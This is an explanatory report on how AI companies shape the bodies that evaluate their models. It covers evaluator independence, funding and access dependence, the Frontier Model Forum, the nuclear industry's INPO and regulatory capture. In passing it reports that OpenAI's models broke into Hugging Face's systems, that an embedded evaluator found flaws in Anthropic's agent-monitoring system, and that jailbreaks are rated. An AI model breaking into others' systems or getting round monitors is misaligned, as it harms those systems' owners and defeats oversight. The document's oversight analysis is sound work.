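# Industry influence over the design of independent AI evaluation bodies

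## Evaluation bodies and the ways a firm can shape them

An AI evaluation body is an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or checks its safety practices. Government institutes, non-profits and commercial firms all do this work. The company under test often shapes the arrangement by helping to found the body, paying it, lending it staff, or setting the terms of its access to a model. When a company helps to charter the body that will evaluate it, the verdicts might change, some risks might go untested, and the public might learn less than it otherwise would. The tests might also improve, because a model's maker knows it best.

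Many of these arrangements date from 2026. A California law passed in September lets a state agency designate "independent verification organisations", though no developer has to use one. Illinois will require large developers to have a yearly third-party audit from 2028. In the White House accord, a voluntary agreement of 29 September, six companies promised outside auditors, among other things. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that these efforts are moving faster than the work of designing the evaluation bodies. For now, they write, the companies that build the leading models largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results.

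### Tests, audits, certificates and accreditation

The vocabulary comes mostly from product safety, where it is older and tidier than in AI. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, separates testing from attestation. A laboratory that measures the lead in a toy's paint tests it and produces data. An attestation is a formal statement that the toy meets its requirements, which someone has to decide to issue.

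"Evaluation" is the usual term in AI, and it is a loose one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses an AI system or the organisation that runs it. An audit is a narrower activity, in which the auditor gathers evidence about a firm's activities, records and claims and compares it with a stated requirement. For example, if a developer has promised to secure its model files in a certain way, the auditor checks whether it has done so.

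Certification is attestation by a third party, as when an independent certifier confirms that a refrigerator qualifies for the US government's ENERGY STAR label. Accreditation is a higher body's finding that a laboratory or certifier is itself competent and impartial. The US workplace safety agency does something similar when it recognises private laboratories to approve products for workplace use and then continues to audit them.

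Most outside work on AI models is evaluation in the loose sense, meaning there is no agreed pass mark. Standards are still immature, and Brundage and colleagues add that evaluators typically work under one-off confidential contracts. Toy testers can check lead levels against a legal limit, but AI evaluators often have to choose what to measure, how much effort to put into testing and what counts as worrying, so anyone who influences those choices influences the result.

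The other distinction concerns who performs the assessment. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for these terms, an AI company that tests its own model before release carries out a first-party assessment. A hospital that tries out a chatbot before buying it carries out a second-party assessment, because it has a user's interest in the answer. Third-party assessment needs someone who is independent of the provider and has no such interest, like the outside laboratories that must test children's products in the United States. (ISO/IEC in fact count regulators among the second parties, since they act for users. Writers on AI usually call government institutes third parties, and the difference rarely matters.)

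Under a note in the ISO/IEC standard, an outside consultant's work still counts as first-party if the firm controls the consultant and the consultant acts on its behalf. ISO/IEC also give investors in a product as an example of first parties. Whether an evaluator is a first party therefore depends on who controls it, not on whether it has a separate name and office.

Self-assessment remains the norm. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 136 provisions on evaluation, of which 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow an independent third party, with some overlap where a rule offers a choice. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author of the Kalkar paper, said in a keynote that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

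### Seven points of influence

Design influence is a tested firm's say over an evaluation body's make-up and rules. It differs from pressure on a single verdict, such as a phone call asking an evaluator to soften a paragraph. A clause written two years earlier that lets the firm comment on every draft is an example of design influence, and it may make such a call unnecessary.

A firm can have this kind of influence at seven points, and at each one it can change the results without making any published finding false.

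1. Mandate. A body with a charter to look for catastrophic misuse will, quite honestly, publish nothing about users who grow emotionally dependent on a chatbot. Kalkar and colleagues observe that current plans for verification organisations do lean this way, towards catastrophic risks and towards the model rather than its uses.
2. Board and appointments. Directors who owe their seats to industry can pick a research head who finds a given danger far-fetched, and the body then never gets round to studying it.
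3. Money. An evaluator hoping for a renewed contract has a reason to write up a borderline result as inconclusive. The payer need not be a single firm. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would have companies pool money in a common fund, with their own industry consortium convening the founders. That loosens each firm's hold on its evaluator but leaves the industry as a whole with a hand in the fund's design.
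4. Staff. People who used to work at the firm, or would like to, may share its sense of which failures are realistic and test only for those.
5. Access to models and data. An evaluator who can only type questions and read answers may truthfully report finding no hidden behaviour, when the behaviour would have shown up only in the model's internal workings. At the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user.
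6. Methods and scope. A tester with time for a hundred attempts to break a safeguard will probably find fewer holes than one with time for a hundred thousand, and both will report their counts correctly.
7. Publication. If the firm can hold reports back, readers may see a run of favourable findings, each of them accurate, and never learn that there were others.

Little of this is specific to AI. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, sets rules for government auditors. One chapter of those rules, GAO's *Independence*, lists many of the same threats under "undue influence": outside interference with an audit's scope, its procedures, the time allowed, appointments and pay, funds, and the content of the report. GAO also tells auditors to weigh threats together as well as individually, because they add up. That seems right for AI evaluators too, since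 a modest fee, a short deadline and a right to see drafts may each be tolerable alone but not in combination.

A firm can also influence an evaluation by controlling access to the system being tested, since it usually holds the only copy. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) divides control over an evaluation into design authority, which is the power to decide what to test and how, and infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing power, data, money and model access that the test needs. The paper applies this distinction to twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by government AI institutes. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing. There is no record of Kenya running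 a model. Across the cases studied, evaluators who had design authority but lacked infrastructure authority were at most partly independent.

This finding is somewhat weaker than it sounds. Adan and colleagues count an evaluator as independent only if it can keep testing without putting its access at risk, so relying on someone else's infrastructure counts against an evaluator by definition. In most of their cases, a better-funded partner held the resources, not a firm under test. Even so, a say in writing the test is worth much less to an evaluator that cannot run it.

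### What "independent" means

GAO distinguishes two kinds of independence. Independence in fact, which GAO calls independence of mind, is actual freedom from influences that would compromise the evaluator's judgement. Independence in appearance depends on whether a reasonable and informed outsider would believe the evaluator has that freedom. GAO asks auditors to imagine an outsider who has relevant knowledge and weighs all the facts, including any safeguards.

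An evaluator can have either kind of independence without the other. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports a case that concerns the appearance of independence. In the summer of 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who then joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. Nothing in this suggests that the findings were wrong, but GAO's informed outsider would still want to know the dates and who else reviewed the work.

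A conflict of interest here means a tie that gives an evaluator a reason to favour or harm the firm under test, whether or not the evaluator acts on it. Medicine has worked this out most carefully. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict as a set of circumstances that creates a risk of undue influence, and treats the label as a judgement about the situation, not the person. Doctors often answer that money would never sway them, but outsiders can see only the circumstances. They cannot inspect motives, and often cannot check the decision either, at least until the damage is done.

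The wording "favour or harm" is deliberate, because an evaluator with no tie to a company could still have a settled view of its models before testing them. Curi also reports complaints that some evaluators, including people at METR, are too close to effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry about catastrophic AI risk. GAO lists political and ideological convictions alongside financial interest as threats to objectivity.

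Access dependence is an evaluator's reliance on the tested firm's goodwill for models, data, staff interviews or future invitations. It can remain even when the firm pays the evaluator nothing. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies have given it model access and free usage, which it needs for its evaluations and research. An organisation in that position has no fees to protect, but it still has a reason to protect its future access.

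"Nominally independent" means only that a body's name, legal form or contract presents it as independent, and that someone still has to check whether it is. The check involves asking, for each of the seven points, who decides, who can reverse the decision, and what protects the evaluator from the firm. The answers may show that the body is independent. The GAO, for example, accepts some audit offices inside government as independent if the law stops the audited agency from abolishing them or interfering with the scope, timing and reporting of their work.

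An evaluator that depends on a firm for access can still find faults in its systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in March 2026 in which Anthropic let a METR employee in as an embedded evaluator, meaning an outsider who works inside an AI company with access to some internal systems and staff. The evaluator spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. However, a company that volunteers first may not be typical of those that follow.

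### Who evaluates AI in late 2026

Five kinds of organisation do the work or shape how others do it.

| Kind | Examples | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | UK AI Security Institute; the AI testing centre in the US Commerce Department (the "US institute", since its official name keeps changing) | Public funds |
| Non-profits | METR; Redwood Research | Donations and grants |
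| Companies | Irregular, a security firm that tested OpenAI's GPT-5; Accenture's evaluation practice, a venture with Anthropic | Fees from clients |
| Industry consortia | Frontier Model Forum | Member companies |
| University centres | Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) | University funds, grants and gifts |

The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of AI firms, differs from the other bodies in this group. It publishes accounts of how its members approach third-party assessments, so it influences evaluation mainly through methods and scope rather than through verdicts of its own. Evaluators have their own network, the AI Evaluator Forum, whose AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. Governments have the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members,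 including Kenya, Singapore, the European Union and the United States.

These kinds of body overlap. The UK institute supports METR, and the chief executive of Transluce, another evaluation organisation, is also a professor at Berkeley. The AI Security Institute (2026) reports that industry leaders and civil society groups attended the government network's 2026 meeting in Seoul, which coincided with the network's first guidance for third-party evaluators. A body's kind is therefore a poor guide to its independence. A government institute may rely on companies for access, while a commercial evaluator with many clients may be able to afford to lose one.

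### Three positions

The first position is that AI firms should help design their evaluators because they understand the systems best. A White House official made roughly this case to Curi, saying that the companies have the most expertise and should reach a consensus among themselves. The second is that shared design ends in capture, a lasting shift in which an oversight body serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. The third is that private evaluators can stay honest if rules bind them. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors.

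Part of the disagreement is about how firms influence evaluators. If they do it mainly through fees, disclosure and pooled funding might deal with most of the problem, and the third position looks strong. But if they do it through the mandate and access, an evaluator could follow every rule about money and still examine only what the firm was willing to show. The positions also differ on whether firms' knowledge improves the tests more than their interests bias them, whether a government body avoids the problem or has its own version of it, and who should decide which risks should be tested for.

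## The case for letting AI firms help design their evaluators

People who want AI firms to help design evaluation bodies make four claims, which appeal partly because they require little trust in the firms' motives. First, firms have most of the expertise. Second, outsiders who know little about a model's history and internal workings will write tests that miss its real dangers. Third, firms cooperate more readily with rules they helped to write. Fourth, a voluntary body can start work before a legislature acts.

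### Expertise, cooperation and speed

A White House official told Curi in September 2026 that the companies have the most expertise and understand what the government's voluntary framework requires. "These people are not 12-year-olds," the official said. AI companies and safety officials also say that the research community has always been small and that people from the leading labs are well suited to judge what a model can do.

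Other industries have had the same shortage. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill observed that industries tend to police themselves where the technology is complex, few people understand it, and government cannot match those people's salaries.

In its guidance on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum argues that outside testers may need developers' inside knowledge, and gives examples. To repeat a developer's test, an outsider may need a near-identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules, because a small change in wording or settings can alter the result. To find out what a model could do if its safeguards failed, a tester may want a version with limited safety training, which normally only the developer has. A tester without a list of known weaknesses may spend the available time rediscovering them.

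All of that supports giving evaluators more information, but it doesn't by itself justify giving firms a say in how the evaluator works. A developer could hand over prompts and documents without choosing the evaluator's directors or approving its methods. The best argument for giving firms a say is probably that outsiders don't always know what to ask for, and a developer can tell them when a test measures the wrong thing. For instance, a hacking exercise might measure skill at puzzles instead of the ability to attack real systems. That example also comes from the Forum, but in the Forum's version outside reviewers catch the mistake in the developer's test. The Forum accepts that outsiders using their own methods can find risks that internal teams overlook, so each side knows things the other doesn't.

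The White House official who called for a consensus also complained that the leading companies "haven't agreed on anything". Seeking agreement is reasonable, because a company that has accepted a method in committee will find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result later. Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* quotes companies that support a shared method. Sarah Heck of Anthropic called the framework a great example of how industry can work together, and Owen Larter of Google DeepMind said it would let organisations assess jailbreaks (repeatable techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) consistently. But these firms are praising a document they helped to write. Their statements are evidence that competitors can agree on a method, but don't yet show that they will accept an embarrassing result from it.

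The claim about speed is the easiest to accept. Curi reports a general consensus that Washington is unlikely to act quickly, and the White House accord did not have to wait for Congress. According to Mark Zuckerberg, company leaders drafted its principles themselves (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). But firms can leave a voluntary arrangement as quickly as they entered it. Henry Papadatos, who runs SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' efforts are good but rest only on goodwill, which is not enough.

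### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the main body through which AI firms already influence evaluation together. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta now have board seats too. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, representatives of the fee-paying member firms make up its board. The Forum has the US tax status of a business association, though it says it does not lobby. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, one from each company. None is a chief executive, and at least four hold jobs in policy or external affairs. The Forum's operating revenue rose from $2 million in the 2024 financial year to $3 million in 2025.

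For that money, it has published a wide range of work on evaluation, including a classification of biological safety tests, early best practices for safety evaluations, and guidance on when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. A March 2025 paper proposes three tiers for reporting the results of biological tests: public, shared only with trusted experts, and private. There is good reason for secrecy here, since a detailed account of what a model can do with pathogens might help someone who wants to cause harm. Still, the paper reflects the members' own views on how much of their results outsiders should see.

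The jailbreak framework is more recent. It combines scores for how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it opens up, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Without a common scale, one organisation might dismiss a flaw that another treats as an emergency. The Frontier Model Forum is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. It will review them in consultation with its members, so the firms whose safeguards the scale rates will help decide which objections to accept.

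The Forum also helps pay for tests. In late 2023 its four founding firms and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund, now a $12 million effort. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grantee, SecureBio, built a 322-question test, with original photographs and micrographs, of whether a model can help someone fix problems in virus experiments. Safety teams, regulators and academics can all use it. This is a decent example of company money producing a tool that outsiders needed. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, originally managed the fund, but the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum, a consortium of firms whose own models are tested, took over managing the grants.

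The Forum's annual report describes no inspections of members, no grades and no penalties. Its guidance on outside assessors expressly does not prescribe standards, and it recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. Advocates have to look outside AI for an example of competitors, or at least peers, who inspect and grade each other.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

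In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's commission on the accident called for strict federal standards and also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Two months after that advice, US utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published INPO's own account of itself in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* in May 2026. According to that account, every company licensed to build or run a commercial US reactor has been a member since INPO was created.

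The firms that INPO inspects have about as much influence over its design as firms could have. Its board consists of utility chief executives and INPO's own chief executive, and it approves the members' dues, which supply most of a budget of about $110 million. Members help write the standards, and loaned and liaison employees make up about a third of the technical staff. A council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry has only an advisory role.

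Even so, the inspections look demanding. The National Commission described a team of about 20 people who spent two weeks analysing a plant's data, two weeks on site and one or two more writing up and reviewing the findings. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were industry employees on loan for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers who joined for that one inspection and could not come from the utility under review. INPO visited each site every two years. Since 2021 it has alternated full reviews with smaller visits, sending fewer people to plants with good records.

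INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. At an annual conference, its president reveals every site's grade to the utilities' chief executives in a private room. When the National Commission looked, roughly 40 per cent of sites had a 1, 40 to 50 per cent a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 would trigger a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010) that he returned calls from INPO's chief executive immediately, and that he always knew what was happening at his company's two reactors but knew less about some of its coal units.

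The public does not see these grades. INPO argues that if plant staff's words might become public, they would speak less frankly, and utilities would do only what the law requires. Ellis, who led INPO in 2010, listed confidentiality among the sources of its accountability, alongside numerical grades, industry pressure and insurance rates. This is an unusual use of "accountability", but it fits because the executives account to one another.

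A poor INPO evaluation can cost a utility money as well as embarrass it. INPO sends its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer the utilities jointly sponsor, and its findings affect members' premiums. According to GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), this insurer covered damage to the plants and the cost of replacement power, but companies that insured the utilities against claims from the public did not receive the reports. The financial pressure therefore came mainly from losses that the owners themselves would suffer.

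INPO has a federal regulator behind it, the NRC, which licenses and inspects plants and can fine their owners. If INPO learns that a utility has broken federal rules without reporting it, INPO has committed to making sure the NRC finds out. In August 1990 the NRC began requiring its inspectors at each plant to read INPO's evaluations, though they could not keep copies or base enforcement on them.

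The GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, but it did find that the NRC relied on INPO in some ways. The NRC carried out ten special inspections of plants' management systems in 1981, then cut the number to three to six a year because INPO was doing similar work. In roughly the two years before the review, the NRC also decided not to issue about 12 public safety notices because INPO had already warned the utilities privately. One would have covered wrongly adjusted relief valves at three plants. The public could still read the utilities' own reports of such events, but not the NRC's view that other plants might have the same problem. The GAO recommended issuing the notices regardless.

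*Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's account of nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, treats INPO as a surprising success for what he calls communitarian regulation. The industry most likes to cite the rise in US reactors' running time, from about 60 per cent in the year after the accident to more than 90 per cent by 2010. That measures output rather than safety, although INPO also reports fewer unplanned shutdowns and low radiation doses. A harder problem is isolating INPO's own contribution, because it covered every US plant while the NRC was regulating all of them too, and there is no group of similar plants without INPO for comparison.

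There is better evidence that INPO was not lenient. Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, criticises it for the opposite fault, calling it a bloated organisation that pursues safety with no regard for cost. For AI, INPO is therefore a counterexample to the idea that firms will always create a lenient examiner for themselves, although the arrangement left the public less informed.

### Which conditions carry over to AI

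Utilities had strong reasons to want a strict INPO. The accident at one company's plant had halted nuclear development, and the lesson, as Morris put it, was that the industry would "sink or swim together". Utilities also mostly did not compete for the same customers, so one could lend its engineers to inspect another's plant without much fear of losing business.

President Trump reasoned similarly about the White House accord. Scribner and colleagues report that he told reporters the companies would be "policing each other" because their businesses are at stake if something goes wrong. This is plausible for a catastrophe, since the public and Congress might not distinguish between AI companies. It is much less plausible for everyday harms, because if one firm's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, its competitors may gain customers.

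Competition also makes peer inspection harder. When Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, some people thought it unlikely because the competition is so fierce, according to Curi. Competitors can still cooperate on safety, as some US utilities do by sharing safety information. But an AI researcher inspecting a rival lab might learn the design of next year's product, which is unlikely to happen when a nuclear engineer visits another company's plant.

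Industry self-policing also needs a regulator in reserve. The National Commission called it a supplement to government oversight and gave two examples of what happens when that oversight is missing. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme in 2008 as "fundamentally flawed", after banks had misjudged their exposure to a fall in house prices. The US environmental regulator, meanwhile, stepped back from regulating coal ash while electric utilities followed a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam holding the ash gave way in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons.

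AI's voluntary bodies have some government backing, including the coming audit requirement in Illinois, but the United States has no AI regulator comparable to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors permanently on site and can withhold a licence. This condition is therefore only partly met, and it is the one governments could most directly supply.

Underwriters Laboratories, now a large product-safety organisation, illustrates a different condition, in which the evaluator's funders lose money when accidents happen. According to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*, it grew out of William Henry Merrill's inspections of electrical equipment at the 1893 world's fair in Chicago. Merrill set up a laboratory above a fire insurance patrol station, and *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, an encyclopedia entry, names two groups of fire insurers as its early backers. If Merrill passed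 a faulty device and a building burned down, insurers would pay the claim, so they had a financial reason to want honest tests.

This precedent is weaker for AI firms because the insurers did not make the devices. It supports private testing, and giving whoever bears the losses a say in its design, but not giving that say to the manufacturer. In AI, the developers pay for the Forum, while the victims of a cyberattack or a dangerous virus would mostly be other people. Developers would be closer to the insurers' position if they, or companies insuring them, had to pay for such harm.

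### Could competitors agree on weak tests?

Firms that design a test together may settle on one that none of them expects to fail, even if they all act in good faith. If a standard needs everyone's consent, the member with the most to lose can hold out for an easier version.

In offshore drilling, the quick start that looked like an advantage of voluntary bodies helped delay a mandatory safety rule by nearly two decades. In late 1991 the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's trade association, asked the federal regulator to postpone the rule so that the industry could write its own standard, and the regulator agreed. Oil Change International's *API is compromised says deepwater report*, a campaign group's account that quotes the National Commission, reports that the industry's 1993 document lacked a key element of standard safety management and did not cover drilling rigs, and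 that a mandatory rule came only after the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

Defenders of shared design can reply that the fault lay with the kind of body involved. Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks* reports the commission's conclusion that the Petroleum Institute could not reliably set standards while it was also the industry's chief lobbyist. Yet the commission, which had studied a weak industry standard closely, still recommended an industry safety institute on INPO's model to supplement government oversight. The commission's staff wanted an independent group that could audit, reward and punish companies, and said that no lobbying organisation should run it, according to Insurance Journal's *White House Panel* (2010).

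INPO comes close to that description. It stays out of public and legislative campaigns for nuclear power, and its standards often go beyond federal requirements. Careful utilities gained nothing from a weak test, because another utility's carelessness could ruin them. The Forum also says it does not lobby, but several of its directors handle policy for their companies, and it has no power to audit anyone. Whether its members want strict tests depends on how much they expect to suffer from each other's failures, which is hard to judge on present evidence.

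The Frontier Model Forum plans to check whether different assessors using the jailbreak framework give the same jailbreak similar ratings. If some of those assessors had no ties to the Forum's members, the exercise could also give an early indication of whether the firms rate their own failures more leniently than outsiders do.

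## The case that shared design ends in capture

Opponents of shared design expect an evaluator that an AI firm helped set up to drift towards the firm's interests, even if everyone involved means well. The drift could come from lopsided incentives, the firm's control over information, or an outlook that the evaluator and the firm come to share. Most of the research behind these ideas is about government regulators, and some of it applies better than the rest to AI evaluators.

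### Concentrated gains and diffuse losses

In 1971 the economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, attacked the belief that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. As a rule, Stigler argued, an industry acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit. (The article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", according to Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, although people now associate the idea with it.)

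The explanation is that people follow a policy closely only when they have enough at stake. US quotas on imported oil cost the country at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, or roughly $25 a person. That was too little to make it worth studying oil policy, let alone organising against it. The oil industry had far more at stake, and a politician who opposed the quotas could expect it to back a rival at the next election. The same was true of farm subsidies, airport subsidies and unnecessary naval shipyards. A politician who opposed them all could not stay in office on the votes of people who were only mildly annoyed by them.

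Stigler's most vivid example is the limits that every US state put on the size and weight of trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with trains. Across the states, limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the railways specialised in long hauls and trucks threatened them less, and where the roads were good. Good roads are a respectable public reason for allowing heavy trucks, so even in Stigler's data the railways didn't get everything they wanted.

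The charter of an AI evaluation body may be easier for industry to shape than a truck law. A draft charter might give developers ninety days to comment before the evaluator publishes anything. That could keep a damaging report out of the news until after a launch, and users would be warned later about a risk they may never have heard of. The developer will send lawyers to the drafting meeting, where users will have no representative. Voters also have no say in a charter that is negotiated privately.

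Stigler mostly had in mind firms that want more regulation because it keeps out competitors. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes the reverse, corrosive capture, in which firms weaken rules or their enforcement to save money. Corrosive capture is the more obvious worry in AI testing. But the two can occur together, since a test that the largest developers already pass requires nothing new of them and may still burden a small rival.

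### Information and outlook

An overseer can also lean towards a firm because it knows only what the firm shows it. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017) models this with a legislature that decides whether to give an agency power over a firm. The firm understands what different rules would do, but the agency can learn this only by watching the firm regulate itself. As the subject gets more complex, the outcome moves closer to what the firm wanted, without the need for bribes or threats.

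AI evaluators are often in the agency's position. The Frontier Model Forum argues that outside testers may need developers' inside knowledge, and under this model, depending on developers for that knowledge biases the result.

The model's second result complicates the case against shared design. When the agency wants something different from the firm, the firm invests less in regulating itself because it fears the agency will exploit that work. A developer might likewise run fewer internal tests for some danger if it expected a strict outsider to read the results.

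The third mechanism is the hardest to pin down. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) asks why US financial regulators so often sided with the banks in the two decades before the crash. Many officials seem to have sincerely believed that lightly regulated markets were good for the public. Kwak argues that they came to believe this because people trust members of their own group, defer to people with prestige and go easier on people they see regularly. In the experiments he cites, these effects appear even when the groups or the prestige are arbitrary. In one, players offered more money to people with a "star" for a trivia quiz, although the experimenters had in effect handed out the stars at random.

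Kwak also tells a story from 2010, when staff setting up a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution. An executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person said. That person worked for the bank's regulator, which kept examiners on site.

An evaluator embedded at an AI company works in similar conditions. Embedding gives evaluators the best view of the company, but it may also do the most to make them feel part of it. The three weeks that a METR employee spent inside Anthropic in 2026 were probably too short for much of this to happen, but a permanent placement might be different.

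This influence doesn't always favour industry. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose recruits tend to arrive with strong views on protecting the environment. Some AI evaluators may be similar, having taken the job because they worry about AI. But they also belong to the same small research community as the developers' staff, and some used to work at the companies they test. It is hard to say which influence is stronger.

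Kwak (2016) admits in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because regulatory decisions always have several possible causes and data on social ties, such as whose children go to school together, are hard to come by. Kwak still takes the idea seriously because rules against bribery offer no protection from this kind of influence.

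### A test for capture

Since almost any decision benefits somebody, it is easy to see capture everywhere. Carpenter and Moss therefore propose a demanding test, under which a person who alleges capture should do three things:

1. Say what the public interest requires, specifically enough that someone else could show the account to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
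3. Show that the industry acted deliberately to bring this about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

Proving capture takes more than showing that a firm had a motive and gained. Carpenter and Moss illustrate this with a letter from 1892, in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new federal railway commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's wish for supervision, that the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would grow friendlier to the railways with age. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. It is good evidence of what one well-connected lawyer expected, but it doesn't establish what the commission went on to do.

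The third step is also where most AI cases get stuck. One example is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. The first step is manageable because the Act's stated aims include a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests looking for the public interest in statutes in this way. For the second step, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that successive drafts weakened the code until protections for human rights became optional. Its source is an article by critics of the code, but anyone can compare the drafts.

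The firms may have caused the change, since industry took part in the drafting and technology companies lobby the EU heavily. However, Birhane and colleagues also report that the president of the European Commission had called for deregulation and that German authorities wanted to stay attractive to technology companies, so the drafters may have been heading for a lighter code anyway. A critic could reply that years of lobbying had persuaded politicians to want lighter rules. That may well be true, but the critic would have to prove it too. The best evidence that firms caused the change would probably be a clause that the drafters had defended and then dropped soon after firms objected to it, along with notes of the meetings in between. Even then, the drafters might have dropped the clause because the firms had a good argument.

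Capture would often be harder to prove in an AI evaluation body, because evaluators tend to work under confidential contracts and a researcher might never see the drafts. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard may miss real cases. A lack of proven capture among AI evaluators is therefore only weak evidence that there is none.

Carpenter and Moss also insist that capture comes in degrees. Their concluding chapter, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, considers a regulation with benefits B and cost K, where capture destroys value C. If B − K − C is still above zero (or whatever minimum makes a policy worthwhile), capture is weak and the public is better off keeping the regulation. If the total falls below that line, capture is strong and the public would do better to scrap or replace the regulation. By this measure, an AI evaluator that misses half the dangers might still be worth having,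 but not if its reports reassure people so much that they take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

### What two studies of AI found

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts from January and February 2024. The experts came from government, universities, think tanks and other civil society groups, mostly in the United States. The interviewer showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

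| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems, measures and solutions people discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding and partnerships that steer research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Deference to industry's prestige or technical standing | 7 |
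| Media capture | Influence over journalists and news outlets | 7 |

Agenda-setting matters most for evaluation bodies because it includes the choice of what to measure. One interviewee, an AI ethics researcher, complained that companies treated demographic diversity in generated text and images as "the holy grail" of AI ethics, when it was only a tiny part of the problem. An evaluator who adopted that measure could report every score accurately and still miss most of the harm. Interviewees also discussed private auditors, and one thought these auditors were open to cultural capture because they attend and speak at the same events as people from industry.

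The counts need some care because showing people a list encourages them to recognise what is on it, the sample was small and not random, and Wei and colleagues contacted nobody who worked at the time for a developer of general-purpose models. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it had. No interviewee suggested that firms were seeking capture through the structure of governance bodies, the category that an evaluator's charter would roughly fit. The interviews took place in early 2024, before most of the current arrangements existed, so this may only mean that there was little to notice.

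Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as officials who own shares in the firms they oversee), market influence, avoidance of the law, and influence over knowledge and public debate. They looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. One of the 27 is standard-setting by consortia without other stakeholders. The Frontier Model Forum's scale for rating jailbreaks comes close to that description, although the Forum has asked for public comments.

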